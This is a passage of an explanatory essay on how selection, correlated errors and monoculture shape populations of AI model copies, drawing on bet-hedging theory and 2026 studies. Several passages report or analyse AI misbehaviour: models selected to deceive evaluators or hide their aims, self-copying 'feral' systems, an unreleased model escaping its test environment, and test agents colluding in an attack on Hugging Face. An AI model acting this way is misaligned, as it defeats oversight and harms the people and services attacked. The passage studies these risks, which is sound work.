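Selection can therefore favor bold designers in this model, so the model does not show that selection favors caution. Suppose one lineage always produces successors with a fitness of 1.4, while half of another's successors have a fitness of 3 and half have 0.5. If successors do not inherit their parents' fitness, the second lineage averages 1.75 in every generation and takes over. If they do inherit it, the fitter half soon outnumbers the rest and the lineage's average fitness rises toward 3. This is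 the advantage of heritable risk that Heller and Robson found.

Fitness need not rise in Harris's model, because a program could design worse and worse successors. Harris proves that it does rise under a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a probability η of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. If the fitness that programs can reach also has a finite upper limit, mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and almost all programs end up close to it.

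This is because a good program's locked copies keep multiplying at the same rate however badly its other successors turn out, so every slower-growing group shrinks as a share of the total. A weaker condition requires only that each program have at least a probability η of producing a successor no worse than itself. With an η of 0.1, this guarantees only that the geometric mean of the population's fitness eventually stays at or above about a tenth of the highest reachable value. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking is not enough, because programs with zero fitness can repeatedly make up a large share of the population.

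Locking makes experiments with new designs less risky, since a failed successor does not remove the original. But it also fills the population with copies that have the same flaws. Harris's theorem assumes that a program's fitness never changes, so it does not cover the risk that people discover such a flaw and shut down every copy.

The model also allows for mistakes in how people allocate compute. If they reward both real capability and successful deception, and the two contributions add up and evolve independently, then under locking and limited fitness, programs end up with as much of both as they can reach. By the same reasoning, evaluators who reward an appearance of caution could end up with AI models skilled at appearing cautious. Harris suggests allocating compute by objective tests instead of human judgment. This could remove the reward for deceiving evaluators, though programs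 might still exploit faults in the tests.

### Natural selection or domestication?

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape advanced AI. He holds that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and that competition between companies and between countries will then favor agents that deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints, even if nobody wants such agents. Boudry and Friederich describe and dispute this argument in *The Selfish Machine*.

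Boudry and Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too broad to support this prediction. Dogs also meet them, yet breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks treats natural and artificial selection alike because the conditions do not distinguish them, although the difference is crucial for predicting which traits will spread. They define domestication as human control over reproduction, so they consider present AI domesticated because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release.

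Domestication can produce dangerous traits too. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. Competition, meanwhile, can make products safer. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became safer in a competitive market because passengers valued safety and regulators demanded it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has many more uses than an aircraft and its developers understand its workings less well.

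An AI that understood how developers were selecting it might hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so hiding its aims cannot explain how selection made it selfish. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and acting against it. This is a reasonable reply to Hendrycks's argument about the origin of selfishness, but it is less reassuring about control, because a harmful habit that no test reveals can survive domestication whatever its origin.

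If Hendrycks is right, the mathematics of growth and competition would determine which gambles AI lineages take, regardless of what people prefer. Selection would favor caution where one failure can end a whole lineage, and gambling where risks are independent or the winner takes all. If AI development is more like domestication, much depends on what developers and customers want. They might choose cautious models for medical advice and bold ones for mathematical research.

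Developers also have foresight, which natural selection lacks. They can discard a reckless checkpoint after it fails a simulated test, before it causes any damage. Its lineage then becomes more cautious without any copies being ruined. But this works only for failures that tests reveal. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous act on each task, a test of 1,000 independent tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. After release, the same model would commit about 100 such acts a day if it carried out a million tasks daily.

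Domestication seems the better description as long as people control which models run and for how long. The growth calculations still apply, because they work the same way whether a harsh winter or a company's decision removes a whole type. But human control adds a choice about the payoffs. If a developer always withdraws a model after a serious failure, one failure ends the use of every copy, whereas restricting only the agents involved keeps more of the risk independent.

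That control could end if AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. They agree that competition among such systems would be dangerous, though they think very intelligent AIs might direct their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. A developer could no longer end a feral lineage by withdrawing the model, so a failure that now threatens every copy might affect only a few. Selection against gambling would then be weaker, except where a flaw in the shared weights let defenders stop all the copies at once.

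## How correlated are the outcomes of copies and related models?

Copies of one language model make many of the same mistakes, and models from different companies share somewhat fewer. In experiments that gave two copies the same question, their errors had an average correlation of about 0.7 to 0.9, compared with usually about 0.4 to 0.6 for two different models. These figures measure shared mistakes, while selection acts on how many copies each model leaves. A single withdrawal can remove all copies of a model even if they rarely err together, and errors shared by every copy need not stop the model from spreading if nobody minds them.

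### How many independent agents is a crowd worth?

The effective number of copies given earlier, 1/ρ, applies to very large groups. For a group of n copies, the earlier formula for the variance of their average simplifies to

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

Setting this equal to σ²/m, the variance for m independent copies, gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to AI agents that bet against one another on questions about popular misconceptions, each with one true and one false answer. The paper also tests four small models from different developers, running each several times without a market. The average error correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models. By the formula, ten copies of one model carry about as much information as 1.4 independent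 agents, and ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 carry about as much as 2.2.

Adding more copies hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.68, a million copies count as

1,000,000/(1 + 999,999 × 0.68) ≈ 1.47

independent ones, so the last 999,990 copies together add only 0.07. Begin and colleagues' markets fit this. With anywhere from five to 40 copies of a Llama model, the market was right 66% to 70% of the time, while a single agent working alone was right 70% of the time. The experiment used only 50 questions per trial, and the focus on misconceptions may have raised the correlation, since all the models learned from text in which those misconceptions are common.

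### Why copies make the same mistakes

Copies usually choose their words with some randomness, and each copy draws its own. Their errors correlate anyway because some questions are harder than others for the model they share. Let p be the probability that the model gets a particular question wrong, and p̄ the average of p over all the questions. If two copies err independently once the question is fixed, the correlation between their errors is

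ρ = Var(p)/(p̄(1 − p̄))

Suppose a model is wrong 90% of the time on half the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. The variance of p, its error rate on each question, is 0.16. Dividing that by 0.25, the total variance of one copy's errors, gives a correlation of 0.64 between two copies' errors. A model that is wrong half the time on every question has the same accuracy, but its copies' errors are uncorrelated.

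*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found this pattern in a much larger experiment, which collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two answers from different models. But after the researchers subtracted each model's average error on each question, almost no correlation remained between copies. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, because the copies were mostly wrong in the same direction by the same amount. By the formula, the 30 copies count as 1.1 independent answers.

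Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its outputs are, lowers the correlation but doesn't always help. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy barely changed. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy clearly fell too. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made copies' answers more than four times as spread out but changed the error of a team of ten by about 1% at most. The extra randomness mainly added noise, which averaging removed. Added noise may not help growth either, because the approximate growth penalty for shared risk depends on ρσ², the correlation times the variance. Noise that lowers ρ by raising σ² leaves that product about the same.

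Preference training can raise the correlation between copies. It teaches a model to favor the kinds of answers that people or other models have rated more highly. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an openly published model, from before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. They argue that preference training pushes a model toward one favored answer to each question. In the formula, this would move p closer to 0 or 1.

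These experiments mostly used small models. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) tested five newer ones, from GPT-5.4-mini to Claude Opus 5.5, on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each model read the openings of 250 games and judged which of two conventions each player used to interpret hints. When the transcript contained evidence about a player, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. The chance that three copies of the same model were all wrong about such a player was 16% for GPT-5.4-mini and 9% for Opus 5.5, a much smaller drop. If the copies had erred independently, those chances would have been 3.4% and 0.15%.

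Opus 5.5 made fewer mistakes than GPT-5.4-mini, but its copies shared a larger proportion of them. When one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, three others did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as much text per answer, but it was no more accurate about these players and its copies were no more independent.

### Models from different developers

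Switching developers removes only part of the correlation. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. On Hugging Face's public leaderboard, where 349 models had answered about 12,000 questions, pairs of models agreed on 42% of their joint errors, compared with 13% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On HELM, another public leaderboard, where 71 models had answered about 14,000 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

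Kim and colleagues then estimated how this agreement varied with the models' characteristics. On Hugging Face, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, the difference for models from the same developer was only 2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 13 points higher on HELM and 5 points higher on Hugging Face. One reason may be that some wrong answers are closer to the truth, so better models are more likely to give them.

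Models from different developers are also not always independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the models were related.

The ρ in the formula covers all questions, whereas agreement on wrong answers leaves out those that at least one model got right. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured ρ for 15 models current in mid-2026. On a mix of fairly easy tests, the average correlation was 0.46 between models from different families and 0.53 within a family. On a harder test, the averages were 0.38 and 0.40.

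Chen's main point is that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail at once. For example, three models can each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, in at least two ways. In the first, there are four equally likely outcomes: all three models fail, or only the first, second or third does. All three then fail together a quarter of the time. In the second, the four equally likely outcomes are that no model fails or that exactly one of the three pairs does, so the three never all fail together.

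In Chen's data, pairwise correlations understated how often all the models failed together. When 67 models from 21 providers attempted 330 mathematics problems, all failed on 17, or about 5%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and some of these apparent failures could be errors in the answer key. Still, the result is relevant to the risk of ruin, which depends on events that affect every copy.

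Forecasts of real events at first seem even more correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training left the average correlation about the same.

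But Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, scored as 1 or 0, which produces high correlations even between unrelated forecasts. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters toss separate coins to decide whether to answer 30% or 70%. Both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.04, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25/0.29, or 0.86. Spiro's correlations therefore cannot show that the models share faults. Better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

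| Task | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between a true and a false answer | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Rough numerical estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Mixed, fairly easy tests | not measured | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| A harder multiple-choice test | not measured | 0.38 to 0.40 |
| Forecasts, including the effect of the common outcome | not measured | 0.74 to 0.82 |

### Shared flaws or hard questions?

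Two students who have never met will miss many of the same questions on an exam, because some questions are hard for everyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that studies of AI models often mistake this effect for similarity between the models. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, a baseline that researchers have to choose.

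Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. For their baseline, they assigned each model an ability and each question a difficulty, and assumed the models were otherwise independent. Against this baseline, much of the apparent excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

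The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, these seemed almost uncorrelated, because the method classified the questions they all missed as hard. When the comparison included other developers' models, the correlation among OpenAI's models became visible. A method that infers difficulty from the models' own failures can therefore miss a monoculture when every model in the sample belongs to it.

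For HELM, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the test to detect their dependence. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models formed two clusters that matched who made them and what they were made from. Differences in subject knowledge did not explain these clusters, so the objection does not account for all of the excess correlation among related models there.

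Two other findings hold up fairly well. Beaumaster and Schrater's baseline, which included difficulty and ability, accounted for most of the joint errors in Hanabi. But three copies of Opus 5.5 were still all wrong 1.66 times as often as the baseline predicted, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no excess. Leaving out any one model did not change the result, though the objection about samples applies to a comparison of five models. The effect of preference training holds up because Begin and colleagues tested each model on the same kind of question before and after that training, so a change in the questions cannot explain the increase.

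The objection does not apply to the raw correlations between copies, which show only that the copies failed together. People also fail together. Beaumaster and Schrater found that three people labeling the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The figure was 2.7 times for emotions in video clips and for forecasts.

Whether a measure of correlation should include shared errors caused by hard questions depends on its purpose. A hospital that uses three AI systems to check one another is harmed when all three miss a diagnosis, whatever the cause. But when lineages compete, a task that every developer's model fails may lose them all the same proportion of customers and leave their shares unchanged, while a flaw in only one lineage reduces that lineage's share. The correlation that remains after accounting for shared difficulty is therefore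 more relevant to relative success.

### From shared mistakes to shared fate

An error affects selection only if it changes how many copies people keep, make or withdraw. If every copy of a model misuses semicolons in the same way and no customer cares, the errors are perfectly correlated but have no effect on selection.

Customers also rarely give all the copies the same task. Suppose a model gets 30% of tasks wrong, and each customer judges it on 1,000 different tasks. Hard and easy tasks average out, so nearly every customer will see an error rate between 27% and 33%, even if two copies given the same task would almost always both succeed or both fail. The model's overall success rate is then steady, but it varies much more if many customers suddenly need the same thing, for example because a popular program has changed and every agent must adapt to it.

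Copies can share an outcome even when their failures are independent, because a developer may respond to one copy's failure by withdrawing them all. Suppose each of a million copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident in a given round. If the developer withdraws the model after the first accident, there is a 63% chance that it withdraws every copy in that round.

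A simple model shows what withdrawal does to the correlation between copies' fitness. Let w be the probability that the developer withdraws the whole model in a round, leaving no copies. Otherwise, let each copy's success vary independently, with mean μ and variance s². The correlation between two copies' fitness is then

ρ = wμ²/(wμ² + s²)

For the risky coding agents from earlier, with independent draws, μ is 1.75 and s² is about 1.56. A 5% chance of withdrawal gives a correlation of only 0.09, even though it makes the lineage certain to end eventually. Error correlations therefore can't be used in place of fitness correlations, and it would be a mistake to compare the measured 0.68 with the flip point of 0.63 in the coding example. No study cited here measured the correlation in fitness.

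Copies' outcomes are correlated for several reasons besides flaws in their weights, including shared evidence. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports error correlations of up to 0.69 between three different models that judged how events had turned out. When one failed, the others often failed too because the evidence they had retrieved was incomplete or misleading.

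*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) separates this effect from errors that come from the model. Suppose several agents read the same document. The document's own error has variance σ², each agent's reading adds an error with variance ν², and these reading errors have correlation γ. The agents' total errors then have a correlation of

ρ = (σ² + γν²)/(σ² + ν²)

If both variances are 1 and γ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.75, so even an unlimited number of agents is equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones. If each agent instead had a separate document with unrelated errors and γ stayed the same, the correlation would fall to 0.25 and the limit would rise to 4. Separate sources or tools can make copies more independent, but errors from the common weights still set a limit.

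Different instructions can also lower the correlation. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. An agent that builds its own memory over months of work for one customer may also become less correlated with the other copies, though these experiments did not test that.

Communication makes errors more correlated. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let five copies see one another's answers and revise their own, disagreement within the team fell by 93%, while the copies' shared error stayed the same. In the human forecasting data that Beaumaster and Schrater studied, pairs of forecasters who could see each other's predictions were both wrong 15% more often than pairs from different teams. Pairs who had only received the same training showed no such increase.

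A developer's decisions affect the most copies. When a developer retrains a model to remove a fault and replaces the old version, every copy that it hosts changes at once. A developer can also pause a model. In July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused an unreleased model that had escaped from a restricted test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A developer has less control over a model whose weights the public has downloaded, since other people can keep running copies with the same flaws after the developer withdraws it.

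### Many copies acting alike

In another incident that month, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, in a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them isolated from one another. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face.

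Shared circumstances explain part of the similarity. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, which gave them the same reason to look for ways to cheat. Also, most of the activity came from a single model, an internal prototype. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that the other main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

But the 700 decisions were not independent, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some assigned work to others. We therefore cannot tell from this incident how often copies would have acted this way without contact, and 700 out of 1,200 is not an estimate of ρ. The 700 were also at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had started.

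According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI responded to the attack by deactivating and encrypting the prototype and barring its own researchers from using it. This stopped every copy, including any that had taken no part in the attack. Because OpenAI encrypted the model instead of deleting it, it could still bring the model back.

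## Would a more varied population of models reduce the shared risk?

Variety reduces shared risk if the copies fail at different times and the failure of some does not cause the rest to fail. A lineage in which some copies take risks and others avoid them can therefore outgrow any lineage whose copies all behave alike. But when people each choose the best available model, the population tends to have too little variety, and models with different names often have the same faults.

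### Why a mix outgrows uniform caution

Heller and Nehama model a very large population in which each member, in every generation, chooses either a safe option or a gamble with a shared outcome. The population's growth depends on the average across both groups.

The coding agents from earlier show how much this helps. With shared luck, a risky act leaves 3 copies or 0.5, and a safe one always leaves 1.4. If a share f of the copies gambles in every round, the lineage multiplies by 1.4 + 1.6f in good rounds and by 1.4 − 0.9f in bad ones. Its long-run growth factor is therefore

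G(f) = √((1.4 + 1.6f) × (1.4 − 0.9f))

| Share that gambles | Good round | Bad round | Long-run growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 34% | 1.94 | 1.09 | 1.46 |
| 68% | 2.49 | 0.79 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 3.00 | 0.50 | 1.22 |

The product under the square root is 1.96 + 0.98f − 1.44f², which peaks at f = 0.98/2.88, or about 0.34. After ten good rounds and ten bad ones, this mix leaves about 1,890 copies for each original one, compared with about 840 if every copy plays safe. A small share of gamblers adds very little risk for the lineage, because the gain in average success is proportional to the share, while the variance is proportional to its square and so is tiny when the share is small.

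The best f is a Kelly fraction. An investor dividing savings between a safe asset that returns 1.4 times the stake and a risky one that returns 3 or 0.5 times would maximize the same formula by putting 34% into the risky asset. Both the investor and the lineage would have to restore that share after every round. If gamblers produced only gamblers and safe copies only safe ones, two good rounds would raise the gamblers' share from 34% to 70%, which is already too high to beat uniform caution. After ten good rounds and ten bad ones, the population would have only about 570 copies for each original.

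The mix must therefore come from a single type that keeps producing both kinds of member. Heller and Nehama assume one genotype that leads to different degrees of risk aversion in different individuals. AI copies with the same instructions and no randomness would all choose alike, so a developer would have to give them different instructions or let each copy choose at random. A developer that made more copies of whichever variant did best in the last round would undo the mix.

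Heller and Nehama also prove when mixing is worthwhile. If the gamble's arithmetic mean is no higher than the safe result, nobody should gamble. If its harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) is at least as high as the safe result, everybody should. If the safe result lies between the two means, a mix grows fastest. For the coding gamble, that range is 0.86 to 1.75. Even if the safe act left just one copy, less than the gamblers' long-run 1.22, the lineage would grow fastest with a quarter of its copies playing safe.

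If copies differ in how risk-averse they are, the share that gambles can be close to the best share for many different gambles. Economists measure risk aversion with a coefficient that is 0 for risk neutrality, 1 for logarithmic utility, and 2 for a chooser who values a gamble at its harmonic mean. If a lineage spreads its copies evenly between 0 and 2, the 33% with a coefficient below about 0.66 gamble in the coding example, which is almost exactly the best share. In Heller and Nehama's simulation of 10.7 million randomly chosen gambles, a population spread this way fell 0.14% short of the best possible growth factor. A population in which everyone had logarithmic utility fell 2.1% short, and one in which everyone was risk-neutral fell 7.7% short.

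The squirrels from earlier, whose light storers all die in a long winter, benefit even more from mixing. If each winter has a 1% chance of being long, the fastest-growing type is one in which 97% of members store little and 3% store a lot. The geometric mean of its yearly survival rate is about 0.71, compared with 0.5 if all members store a lot. An observer might easily mistake such a population for a reckless one, since nearly every member risks dying in a long winter.

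### Playing safe and diversifying

The penalty for shared risk, ρσ², has two factors. Playing safe reduces the variance, σ², while diversifying mainly reduces the correlation, ρ. Starrfelt and Kokko illustrate the difference with their plants, which face dry years half the time and wet years the other half. Besides the two specialists and the generalist, they consider a diversifying type, which turns 44% of its seeds into dry-year plants and 56% into wet-year plants. The table shows the number of offspring, scaled so that the best result is 1.

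| Type | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Variance for one plant | Correlation between plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1.000 | 0.580 | 0.790 | 0.762 | 0.044 | 1 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.040 | 1 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0 | none to measure |
| Diversifier | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 0.042 | 0.01 |

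Biologists call the generalist's safe strategy conservative bet-hedging. The diversifier's individual plants each face about as much risk as the specialists. Many do badly every year, but they rarely all do badly in the same year. This is diversified bet-hedging, and here it does better than either specialization or conservative bet-hedging. Starrfelt and Kokko point out that a type can combine the two kinds of bet-hedging in any proportion.

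More variety within a lineage can also lead selection to favor more gambling. Suppose the coding agents had two risky methods with independent outcomes. If half the copies used each risky method and none used the safe one, the lineage would grow by a factor of about 1.46, as fast as the best mix of safe and risky copies when only one risky method is available. Growth would be fastest, at a factor of about 1.51, if 64% of the copies gambled, split between the two risky methods.

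Whether variety protects a lineage from ruin depends on what happens to the copies that played safe. If failed gamblers left no copies but the safe copies survived, the lineage would grow fastest with about 6% of its copies gambling, though this would raise its growth factor only from 1.400 to 1.403. If the developer withdrew every copy after a failure, any share of gamblers would eventually ruin the lineage. Variants with separate weights may give a developer more choice over which models to withdraw, as when Anthropic disabled only its two newest models in June 2026.

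### Why users choose too little variety

Unlike a lineage, a user can choose a model without considering how many others choose it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that such choices can leave all users worse off, even if nothing goes wrong with the model they share.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, or use an algorithm that is slightly more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

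For example, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Suppose also that ranking errors follow one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's models, with each firm's staff putting the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table gives a firm's average result.

| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own staff | 1.241 | 1.229 |
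| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 1.236, less than the 1.241 each would get if neither did. This is because the second firm to choose has to take the candidate the algorithm ranked second, when its own ranking might have led it to a good candidate whom the first firm's ranking placed too low.

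Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such cases exist if a firm that hires second prefers a fresh ranking to reusing the first firm's equally accurate one, and if it prefers a less accurate rival. Their argument starts from an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own staff. A firm using its own staff would do better against a rival without the algorithm, because that rival would more often leave the best candidate available. Both firms would therefore do better if neither had the algorithm.

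The conditions don't always hold. In one common model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in some other cases a firm does better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. The losses can also be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4%, and another in which three firms each get about 0.551 instead of 0.552. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the loss in a more general version of the model. If no candidate has a negative value and every ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one, self-interested choices achieve at least half the best possible total. There is no such limit if rankings can violate the second condition freely.

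These hiring models leave out failures that do more damage because they happen together. Belgaid (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation*, adds them in a model of farms that take fertilizer advice from AI. If one farm uses too much fertilizer, the damage is mostly its own, but if all the farms in a region do so in the same season, the total excess may cause wider harm. Let r₁ and r₂ be the average squared errors of a better and a worse model, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two farms that use the same model. Let λ be the weight that society puts on the square of the farms' average error, relative to the farms' own losses. If the two models' errors are independent and there are many farms, society gains when some farms switch to the worse model as long as

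λ > (r₂ − r₁)/(2ρr₁)

If r₁ is 1, r₂ is 1.1, and ρ is 0.25, society benefits from variety when λ exceeds 0.2. At a λ of 1, society would do best if 38% of the farms used the worse model, which would reduce the total loss by about 6%. Yet no farm would switch on its own, because it would bear the entire loss of accuracy while everyone shared the benefit of more independent errors.

A similar gap affects spending on safety. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model AI agents whose failures can spread to other agents. In their model, the people who run the agents spend too little on preventing failures, and the shortfall is proportional to how far the failures spread. Nagaraj and Lee, Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, recommend limiting shared dependence on any one base model before problems occur. Their numbers are illustrative, so their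 work supports the direction of the effect but does not measure its size.

### Whom does variety protect?

A lineage that varies its own copies protects itself, but this may do little for society. If every developer had 34% of its copies take the same gamble, each lineage would grow faster than a cautious one, but about a third of the world's agents would fail at once in every bad round. Customers and bystanders would bear much of the damage, which the growth calculation leaves out.

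Society could instead have many lineages, each uniform but different from the others. An accident might then ruin one lineage but leave most users unaffected. Variety between lineages is good for society but does not protect the lineage that is ruined.

Competition does give some developers a reason to differ from their rivals. Starrfelt and Kokko's approximation for the change in a type's share includes the correlation between the two types, ρ₁₂. Suppose two models have the same average success, close to 1, the same variance σ², and copies that all share their model's luck. The first model then has an average advantage in the next round of

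(q₂ − q₁) × (1 − ρ₁₂) × σ²

where q₁ and q₂ are the models' shares. For a model with 10% of all copies and a σ of 0.2, independence from its larger rival is worth as much as 3.2 percentage points of extra average success. Its expected share rises from 10% to about 10.3%, because some of its good rounds come when the larger model is doing badly and there is less competition. For example, a small AI company whose agents still work during a rival's outage can win customers that it could not win at other times.

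The effect is reversed for the larger model, so the market leader gains if its rivals fail when it does. The smaller model's advantage also does not make it grow faster in the long run, because both models have the same geometric mean. Competition may therefore encourage small developers to try something different, but it gives less reason to do so to the developers with the most users, whose failures matter most to society.

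### What variety costs

The most direct drawback is that some users get worse models. Belgaid used published test results for nine kinds of prediction model and five Moroccan cereal crops to estimate this trade-off. Dividing the farms equally among the three best models raised their average squared error by between 23% and 99%, depending on the crop. Belgaid then looked for the best division that raised the error by no more than 10%. With an assumed ρ of 0.25 and λ of 20, this division reduced the total modeled loss by 11% to 42%. The reduction fell to between 1% and 16% when the errors shared by each model's users had a correlation of 0.5 with those of the other models, and it practically disappeared at 0.95. Belgaid chose these correlations and the value of λ as illustrations, so the results show how the benefit depends on them but don't estimate what real farms would save.

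Variety also leaves more systems to secure. Suppose each model has an independent 2% chance per year of a flaw that stops it working. If everyone uses one model, the chance of a total failure is 2%. If ten models each serve a tenth of the users, the chance of at least one failure rises to 18%, but the chance that at least half the users lose service in the same year is less than one in a million. The average number of users affected is the same in both cases. But if experts had to divide a fixed amount of attention among ten models, each model might be less secure. And if a breach of any model let an attacker into a network that all the users shared, the relevant risk would be the 18% chance that at least one model fails.

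Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, warn against condemning monoculture by a quick analogy with crops. They argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when everyone uses one algorithm. They also point out that a provider could combine several algorithms into an ensemble that performs at least as well as the separate algorithms would, and often better, though they doubt this is always practical.

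An ensemble solves a different problem from spreading users among models. Suppose three models each err 10% of the time, independently of one another. If everyone relies on a majority vote of the three, the answer is wrong only 2.8% of the time, but it is then wrong for every user. If a third of the users rely on each model, each user gets a wrong answer 10% of the time, but everyone is wrong at once only 0.1% of the time. The ensemble is better for everyday accuracy, but spreading users among models is better if the main danger is that everyone fails at once.

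### Variety in name only

Both methods fail if the models make the same mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether a developer with one set of training data can produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. They found that this depends on where the errors come from.

Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose a lender trains models to recognize good borrowers, and one kind of good borrower makes up one in a thousand applicants. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, every model trained on it may reject such borrowers, however many the lender trains. With 5,000 applicants, the chance falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance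 that all the models fail.

Other errors come from randomness in the training process, such as the order in which it uses the examples. Repeating the training with fresh random choices can then help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for training methods whose prediction on any given case depends mostly on the random choices and rarely on which sample of data the developer happened to collect. Let q be the chance that one model errs on the case. Let s bound the chance that two samples lead to different predictions when the random choices stay the same. For most samples, the chance that all k models err is then at most

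(2q + √s)^k

If q is 0.1 and s is 0.01, five models all fail at most 0.24% of the time, for at least 90% of samples.

Cohen and colleagues also discuss dividing a fixed amount of data between two models. In some settings, two models trained on separate halves are each weaker than one model trained on all the data, but they both fail on the same case less often than the single model fails. This favors variety if the main danger is a joint failure, though each user still gets a weaker model.

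A shared base model can undo much of the benefit of variety. Suppose half of all base models lead to a 2% error rate on some type of case after fine-tuning, and the other half to a 38% error rate. Three models built on separate bases fail together 0.8% of the time. Three built on the same base fail together 2.7% of the time, even if each is fine-tuned independently, because they might all inherit a bad base. A single model's average error rate is 20% in both cases, so tests that report only average accuracy would not reveal the difference.

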